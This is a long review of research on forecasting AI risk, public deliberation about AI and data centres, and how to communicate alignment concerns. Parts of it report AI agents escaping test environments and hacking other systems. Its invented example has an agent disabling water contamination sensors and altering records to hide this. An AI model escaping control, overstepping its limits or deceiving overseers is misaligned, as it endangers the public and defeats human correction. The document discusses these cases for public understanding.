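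Forecasters can guard against both unpacking and the conjunction fallacy by checking that their probabilities for separate outcomes add up to 100 percent. The outcomes must not overlap, so a forecaster can estimate how likely each route to catastrophe is to come first, then add "some other route" and "no catastrophe" to complete the list. The check needs at least three outcomes, because Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities add up to 100 percent for two opposite outcomes but exceed it for three or more. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, such as how many of 1,000 deaths have a given cause, so it may help to imagine 1,000 possible futures and count the catastrophes.

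Mayland begins by checking the definition of every term in a question and how the answer will be decided, and warns that a vague question "might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) at first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert would write "23" whether certain or only half sure that 23 percent would choose it, and in neither case would the answer be the probability of rapid progress. The institute later corrected its wording.

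Tying a broad claim to observable events gives people who disagree something to check. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the other at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. In a related exercise, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results in AI research. For economic effects, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how many companies have deployed AI tools and how many software developers use them.

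Such conditional forecasts also have to be consistent. Suppose a person puts the risk at 20 percent and would raise it to 30 percent if some event happened by 2030, but lower it to 15 percent if it did not. The event must then have a one-in-three chance in their view:

1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 15 = 20

If forecasters think the event is almost certain, they should raise their estimate now. Near-term events may still resolve less disagreement than people hope. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so the results did not show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

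Base rates, or how often similar things have happened before, give forecasters a starting point that does not depend on a vivid story. To forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, Mayland started from the late 2024 figure of 0.27 percent and assumed it would double every year, which gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The panel's median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. The tournament offers some support for Mayland's method, since individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes.

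The choice of base rate matters most when something new has started to affect the outcome. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in the 25 years before the panel's forecast, which gave little reason to expect another solution by 2030. Mayland's estimate was twice the panel's, mainly because he took seriously what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. A different company solved one about 20 months after Hassabis's statement.

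## Public deliberation and local decisions about AI

People who spend several days discussing AI with balanced information tend to come away with a somewhat better opinion of it, though they still want strict conditions on its use. Unlike poll respondents, who answer in seconds and have often barely considered the subject, they first hear arguments on both sides, question experts and learn how other people see the matter. By contrast, American opinion of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, has worsened as companies have tried to build more of them near people's homes.

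### Stanford's deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in 1988, a broad sample of the public answers the same questions before and after discussing them. Participants read briefing material, talk in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. A control group answers both questionnaires without taking part, so that researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway:

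effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran such a poll for Meta, which owns Facebook, on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 controls. After a weekend of discussion, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact had risen from 50 to 54 percent in the United States, 56 to 61 in Germany, 66 to 75 in Spain and 78 to 82 in Brazil.

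These are simple before-and-after changes, so discussion may not be their only cause. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60 to 71 percent by the end. The British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues found that even brief use improves people's opinion of AI. Participants also learned about AI's faults. In the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

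Views on specific rules changed less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 statements and found only four statistically significant shifts in the United States, where chance would produce about two. Across all four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons showed significant shifts, compared with about seven expected by chance, so deliberation did change some opinions.

Opinions changed most clearly on whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations. Among American participants, support for doing this without telling the user fell by 0.6 points more than among controls, from a starting average of 5.1. Support for doing it if users know and can delete their history rose by 0.5 points more than among controls. A poll with only a general question about whether chatbots should remember conversations would have missed both changes.

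Later forums on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, produced similar results. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes one with nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants were positive about agents but less comfortable with ones that complete tasks without showing what they are doing, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. At a November 2025 forum, 503 people in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before finalising an action.

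### Citizens' panels in Belgium, Britain and Switzerland

A citizens' panel usually has fewer members and lasts longer than a deliberative poll, and its members write recommendations together. In early 2024, the Belgian government brought together 60 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU reports how strongly they agreed, on average, with several statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

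| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my professional life | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Changes of more than a point are too large to attribute to chance, even with 60 people. But there was no control group, and participants may have given more positive answers at the end of an event they had enjoyed. The fall in concern about employment is also hard to reconcile with the panel's report, which cites a forecast that 7 percent of jobs will disappear and warns of lost pay and rising unemployment. Perhaps participants had come to see these as problems that governments could manage.

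In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Davies (2024) writes that many of the Belgian panel's messages resembled those of Britain's People's Panel on AI, held in November 2023. This is weak evidence that citizens everywhere reach the same conclusions, since Davies, who attended the Belgian panel as an observer, was comparing it with his own organisation's panel.

A Swiss assembly of 40 people met for four days in November 2025. Participants reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, a statistically significant change, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They still wanted the government to control AI, and proposed a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

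### Whether party gaps narrow

There is little evidence on whether deliberation brings the political parties closer together on AI. Chang and colleagues broke their results down by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by party. They found that gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed.

On other issues, deliberation has sometimes changed partisans' views substantially. Colorado Politics (2026) describes an earlier event of Fishkin's at which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent. On immigration, partisans have heard their own party's position for years, so they may have had more to learn from the other side than they would on AI, where the parties' positions are still new.

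Average opinion can change without people moving closer together. If Democrats' average support for a rule rises from 4 to 5 and Republicans' from 6 to 7, the gap between them stays the same. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also check whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom.

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Because they discussed an actual law, their views could be useful evidence. But if 80 of the national participants were Democrats and 80 were Republicans, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 15 points, so only a large change in that gap would be detectable.

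### Data centres in general and next door

In December 2025, most Americans had heard little or nothing about plans for new data centres. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that, of 1,000 registered voters surveyed, 36 percent supported a new data centre in their own community, 32 percent opposed one and 32 percent were unsure.

Opposition then grew quickly. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that the share of Americans against a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) cites another pollster's finding that strong support had fallen from 13 to 4 percent in a year. In late November, 57 percent of voters were opposed (Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

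The level of opposition to local AI data centers depends on how the question is asked. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put it at 71 percent, while an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that ended the same month put it at 49 percent. Annenberg offered a middle answer, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side.

Annenberg's surveys show that opinion of local data centres can change while opinion of AI stays the same. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points to 61 percent between spring and summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively was 42 percent in spring and 39 percent in summer, a difference that could be chance.

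The table compares general and local opinion within the same polls. It includes two more polls, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) and a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

| Poll | General question | A data centre near home |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | 49% had a favourable view of AI | 36% supported it, 32% opposed it |
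| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 39% expected AI's national impact to be negative, 18% positive | 61% opposed it, 14% supported it |
| YouGov, August 2026 | 51% called new data centres bad for the country, 20% good | Nearly two-thirds opposed it |
| CNBC, October 2026 (supporters of Trump's MAGA movement only) | 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, 27% wanted a pause | 29% supported it, 40% opposed it |

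In these polls, people are more negative about the local version, the reverse of the usual self–society gap. A simple explanation is that people everywhere can use AI, while a data centre's neighbours put up with its noise and its demand for water and power. Someone can therefore want more AI and still oppose a data centre nearby.

The reasons people give support this. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about one in five mentioned local quality of life. Concerns about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining opposition. Still, the opposition goes beyond ordinary reluctance to live near a large facility, since only 53 percent of Americans opposed a local nuclear plant in the same March survey.

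The heaviest users of AI oppose local data centres almost as much as people who don't use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. But 64 percent of the non-users and 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed local data centres. General attitudes to AI may have mattered more before local data centres became a prominent issue. In December, 52 percent of people with a favourable view of AI supported a local data centre and 21 percent opposed one.

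Opinions of both AI in general and local data centres differ by party. In December, Republicans' net opinion of AI (favourable minus unfavourable) was 15 points higher than Democrats', and their net support for a local data centre was 20 points higher. By summer, 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed local construction. In the same survey, the parties differed by 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 15 points on local construction.

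Majorities of both parties can agree even as the parties grow more divided. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that views of data centres had become more negative and more polarised in six months. In CNBC's October poll, 80 percent of Democrats opposed a nearby data centre and 4 percent supported one, while 24 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters supported one.

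As in Stanford's forums, people's answers depend on the conditions. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The rebate was hypothetical. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million.

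Public debate about data centres has lacked the balance of a deliberative poll. POLITICO counted 579 political advertisements about them in competitive races in 2026, and nearly all were negative. Nobody appears to have run a deliberative poll on a proposed data centre, so it is unclear whether balanced information would reduce opposition. It might increase opposition, since residents who first hear about jobs may then learn about water use.

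### Who takes part, and what comes of it

People who think AI replaces workers may be less willing to join discussions about it. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a 2026 study by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs in PNAS. In the study's survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged.

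To test whether the belief causes these attitudes, the researchers ran experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants read about AI replacing human labour in the future, and others read about it creating jobs. Those who read about replacement had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage politically with AI. The difference between the groups shows that the description affected these attitudes, but not whether reading about replacement lowered trust or reading about job creation raised it.

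This is compatible with the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a pessimistic speech made people more likely to want politicians to intervene. Someone can want the government to act and also doubt that taking part in a debate would achieve anything.

If Granulo and colleagues are right, deliberations will tend to attract too few of the people who are most worried about jobs. This could easily happen, because most people who are contacted do not take part. Stanford's pollster interviewed 16,344 people to find its 1,545 participants. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have degrees and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this when they chose the final 40, but they could not correct for the views of the 90 percent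 who never replied. Stanford's controls had also expressed interest in taking part, so comparing them with participants does not show how uninterested people would have reacted.

Organisers also decide what people discuss. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and the 36 statements were all about how chatbots should behave. None addressed whether companies should build more powerful systems. Democracy Technologies notes that Meta had Stanford and another outside organisation run an earlier forum, which protects the process but not the choice of subject. The Belgian organisers avoided opening with a lecture because they did not want to impose a framework, but they began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, which may have made the technology look useful.

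These changes in opinion may not last. The Belgian and Swiss organisers measured opinions at the end of the final session, and Stanford's second survey of opinions about chatbots followed soon after the event. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin used a one-year follow-up to study whether an earlier deliberation influenced how participants voted. Deliberations about AI need similar follow-ups.

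Public deliberation also has weak links to policy. Negotiators had already settled the EU's AI Act by the time the Belgian panel finished, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledges some distance between citizens' concerns and the law in its press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*. Meta promises to report periodically on how its forums affect its decisions, but it remains free to ignore the forums. Opposition to data centres has had faster results, including a one-year halt to new projects in New York.

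### Cases first or principles first

No study of deliberation about AI appears to have randomly varied whether participants began with cases or principles. The Belgian panel started with the demonstrations, discussed how AI might affect participants' own lives, and only then considered what would be desirable for society. The Swiss assembly started with a general lecture and a discussion with politicians, then chose broad issues and finally wrote specific proposals. Both groups ended up more favourable to AI, so neither order seems necessary for that result. But the groups differed in country, year, length and experts, and any of these could have hidden an effect of order.

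The evidence supports including specific cases at some point in a deliberation. Stanford's participants accepted or rejected the same use of past conversations depending on whether users knew about it and could delete the conversations. If they had discussed only the principle "respect privacy", they might have agreed without revealing this. Discussing only specific cases, however, could leave out broader concerns. The Belgian panel worried about a few companies controlling AI and about how to fund social security if fewer people work, but people at a meeting about one data centre might not raise either subject.

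Construal level theory is too uncertain to help in choosing whether to begin a discussion with cases or principles. It is also unknown whether the order affects party gaps, the self–society gap or how long new opinions last. Stanford's online platform moderates small groups automatically, so researchers could test this by randomly assigning 20 groups to begin with cases and 20 with principles, using the same material and experts. They would ask participants about AI's effects on society and on their own lives before the discussion, just after it and a year later.

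## Communicating alignment concerns

After reading that AI might cause human extinction, people see that danger as greater, and they don't seem to care less about the harms AI is already causing. It is much less clear that they then want something done to prevent extinction. People can think that extinction would be terrible and has a real chance of happening this century, yet still rank preventing it below improving health care and education.

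### Why alignment is hard to make personal

A worker can picture losing a job to AI because they know the job and may know someone who has lost one. Failures of alignment are harder to picture because few people have seen an AI system act against its developers' wishes in a way that mattered to them. The worst outcome would also harm everyone at once, so no group has a special reason to worry. The argument for concern consists of general claims that aren't about any particular person or place: AI systems are becoming more capable, training does not reliably give them the goals their developers want, and a very capable system with the wrong goals might stop people from correcting it.

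A self–society gap about jobs need not be a mistake, but nobody can reasonably expect AI to kill everyone except them. Unless a person expects to die of something else first, it must be true that:

P(AI kills me) ≥ P(AI kills everyone)

A campaigner therefore doesn't have to prove that the danger includes the reader, but readers may not think of it as a danger to themselves.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people engage less with information unconnected to their own experience. Most of the supporting research is about other subjects. A simpler explanation is that many people have heard the warnings and think extinction is unlikely.

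People explaining alignment concerns can now cite incidents reported in 2026 in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes. Polls do not clearly show whether these incidents changed opinion. In late September, after public warnings about rogue agents, Quinnipiac University found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). But an agent that escapes from a test might not affect anyone's daily life, so this question could easily miss a change in opinion about loss of control.

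YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers the right danger, but over too long a period to isolate the effect of a single incident. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, so even with a well-timed poll, it is hard to separate the effect of an incident from the effect of prominent people talking about the danger.

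### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its whole future.

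*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of this objection. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

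The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. "Capability" is how likely participants thought AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. The first two rows use a 1–5 scale and the others a 1–10 scale. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the greater risk of false positives that comes from testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000 people) | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
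|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Immediate harms: likelihood within ten years | Not measured | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Immediate harms: impact if they occur | Not measured | −0.42 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

If the warnings distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers, but only one does. That drop of 0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, so it deserves some weight. The third experiment is better evidence, though, because it had more participants and each rated every immediate harm rather than just one. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, which makes a drop as large as 0.42 unlikely.

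The result is strong evidence against the claim that people who worry about extinction must worry less about bias or job losses. Some people who worry about extinction have drawn a stronger conclusion from it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones.

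That caution is justified, because participants did not have to choose between risks. A participant can give 8 out of 10 to both extinction and misinformation, but a government can't spend the same money on both, and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

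*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions. Critics say such talk increases hype and investment in AI and makes technology executives more prominent, leaving less attention for present harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. The article accepts that executives could distract from present harms if they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead. Researchers can't run randomized experiments on how governments respond to talk of extinction, so this part of the dispute will depend on evidence about where money and attention went.

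### How bad people think extinction would be

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was less likely to cause existential catastrophes than immediate harms, which is reasonable. But they rated the impact each would have about equally. Perhaps a 10-point scale leaves too little room above "very bad", or perhaps people don't think about what the end of humanity would involve.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, give reason to suspect the second. They asked people to compare three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

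The first difference involves far more deaths. The second includes the loss of everyone who might have lived later, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, but only 23 percent of people asked in Britain agreed.

Other participants answered versions designed to show why. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. In the last version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of participants who thought the step from 80 percent to everyone was worse.

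| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no reminder | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, with a very good future for survivors | 77% | 67% |

A short reminder of the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and overlook those consequences. The reminder may also have worked as a hint, since mentioning only one consideration suggests that it is the important one. In either case, it changed how people compared two imaginary catastrophes, which is very different from changing what they want a government to do.

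In the first survey in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 percent. Asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's top priority, people gave a median answer of 30 percent. Here too, answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When people in another survey ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

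Two experiments then tried to change these priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, to show them how much larger the stakes of extinction are. This lowered the median chance they required from 20 to 9.5 percent, but they gave extinction hardly any more priority over other issues than the control group did (d = 0.07, which could be chance). In the other, 10 to 15 minutes of training taught people to multiply an outcome's probability by its size. The training did not change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent.

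These answers came from modest online samples between 2022 and 2024, and the questions were not specifically about AI. But the results fit Jain's poll, in which many voters thought AI would probably cause extinction and few called AI a top issue. They also suggest that a campaign could successfully explain the stakes without changing anyone's priorities. Some people may think helping those who are suffering now matters more, and others may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

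### What message tests have found

In 2023, a team led by Tabi Ward tested whether stories about one victim worry people more than statistics do. The researchers wrote short texts about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots, AI-designed chemical weapons and other risks. One version of each text followed a single victim, and the other gave figures for the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

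*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that concern rose after every kind of text, and that stories about one victim raised it more than statistics did. But the extra increase was only 0.06 on the scale of concern, with an interval from just above zero to about 0.12, which is tiny on any ordinary rating scale. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. The experiment is weak evidence about alignment because the texts mostly described misuse and faulty products. It also compared stories with statistics, whereas the case for worrying about alignment is usually an argument.

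Trippenbach and colleagues directly tested messages about extinction. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

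This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any of them changes minds. If a message about jobs made 10 percent more people sign a petition and one about extinction made 5 percent more sign, the extinction message would lose to the jobs message even though it worked. Three messages per theme are also too few to separate the effect of a theme from that of its wording. One first-person line about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health, which is a warning that personal stories are not always persuasive. The researchers work for organisations that run or study public campaigns and want the public to demand regulation, so they have a practical interest in finding a theme that works.

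Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that two well-known warnings from 2025 are likely to fail with the public. They expect *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until people may lose control, to feel unrealistic to people who underestimate exponential growth. They expect the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to provoke defensiveness. They did not test either prediction, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Comparing the two warnings would be informative because the scenario gives dates and events, which make it easy to picture but less likely to be right in every detail, while the book's title makes a sweeping claim in six words.

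In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. This result seems more encouraging, but the change was self-reported, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its writer wants.

Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that describing a real incident can persuade people who aren't persuaded by warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a message as they listened. In July, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings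 with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both groups now found catastrophic risks plausible.

The incident may be the reason, but the August message also differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of saying that it makes people dumber. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and there was no control group. Participants in the July sessions also supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that matters for campaigns.

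### Who gives the warning, and in whose terms

A warning from the leader of an AI company can be credible because the leader knows the technology and seems to be speaking against their own interests, but listeners may also hear it as an advertisement for how powerful the product is. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders. Engagious did not test other messengers, so we can't tell from its results whether conservatives distrusted these three men or found any expert's prediction too speculative. An experiment could attribute the same warning to an AI executive, an independent scientist, a general or a local pastor.

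Campaigners sometimes try to persuade opponents by appealing to their values, a technique called moral reframing. Castelo and Ward tried it twice, though their aim was to make conservatives more favourable to AI in health care rather than more worried about it. In one experiment, some participants read that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity, which conservatives tend to value. Others read that AI would make health care fairer. Conservatives responded about equally to the two arguments, while liberals were clearly less supportive after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90).

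Only about 54 conservatives took part in that comparison, so the researchers recruited 200 for a second experiment and added appeals to tradition and patriotism. Support was again almost identical, at 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one. A small benefit remains possible, but these results give campaigners little reason to expect much from arguing for alignment in conservative terms. The first experiment also suggests that doing so could lose them some existing supporters.

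The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in worry about AI ending humanity suggests that alignment may already be becoming a partisan issue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports that political leaning had no significant effect on overall concern, but that measure covered 16 worries, including scams and misinformation. The parties may share many ordinary concerns about AI and still be dividing over the risk that it ends humanity.

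If that continues, people on both sides may judge alignment concerns more by who holds them than by evidence about AI systems. Asking people to support particular safeguards carries less of this risk than asking them to join the worried side. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Engagious groups, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as a way to turn off an AI system in a crisis, than to "more regulation".

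### Whether vivid persuasion is fair

A vivid story can make a false claim as persuasive as a true one. Most of the stories in Ward's experiment came from news reports, but the most compelling one was an invented account of someone killed by an AI-designed nerve agent. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the related point that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

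Trippenbach and colleagues are open about using this weakness. They explain that people who hear about a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot may think such deaths are more common than they are, yet they recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". They also want worries about jobs and children to create demand for policies that reduce AI's risks in general, including catastrophic ones. But if someone signs a petition because they fear for their job, and the policy would only prevent AI from escaping human control, the campaign has misled them even if everything it said was true.

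Defenders of vivid writing can reply that abstract writing misleads too. A phrase such as "loss of control" may bring so few possibilities to mind that readers underestimate the danger. Without a reminder, most of Schubert's participants did not treat the loss of humanity's whole future as the worst part of extinction. Someone who reads only "a 5 percent risk of an existential catastrophe" may understand the number but not what the catastrophe would mean for the people involved.

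The reply shows that abstract language isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify every vivid story. A story can teach readers what a disaster would be like, which is relevant to how much effort to spend preventing it. But it gives them no reason to think the disaster is more likely, unless it describes something that really happened or a mechanism they hadn't considered. Ward's team suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far by making viewers more afraid of nuclear power than they should be. Campaigners can also ask whether they would accept the same technique from an opponent who told a story about a child whose life an AI-designed drug will save if nobody slows the technology down.

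### One concern written three ways

Each version in the following invented example expresses the concern that an AI system will pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted and that people will fail to stop it.

| Version | Text | What it adds | What it claims beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | AI systems may pursue goals their developers did not intend, and may become too capable for people to correct. | It covers every kind of system and includes permanent loss of control. | "May" could mean one chance in two or one in a million. That people will be unable to correct such systems is a forecast. |
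| Concrete | A water company tells an AI agent to cut costs. The agent turns off the contamination sensors because false alarms are expensive, and alters the records so that engineers don't notice. | It gives a mechanism, and readers can find out whether water companies use such agents. | It implies that companies give agents this much power and that no other safeguard would catch the problem. |
| Personal | You pour your daughter a glass of water. Last week, the AI agent at your local waterworks turned off the contamination sensors to save money, and hid it. By Sunday she is in hospital. | It shows what the failure would mean for a family and makes the reader part of "everyone". | The contamination and the illness are further assumptions, and "you" suggests that this reader is in particular danger. |

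The personal version is the easiest to picture but the least likely to come true, because it requires everything in the concrete version plus a contaminated water supply and a sick child. Both stories also leave out what worries alignment researchers most, a system that nobody can correct. Engineers who discover the problem can turn the sensors back on, so a reader could come away thinking only that waterworks need better alarms.

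A writer could make the message fairer by following the concrete story with the abstract claim and then the evidence: "This example is invented, but AI agents have already escaped restrictions during tests. Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of more capable systems." If these sentences made the message less persuasive, some of its original effect probably came from readers believing more than the evidence supports.
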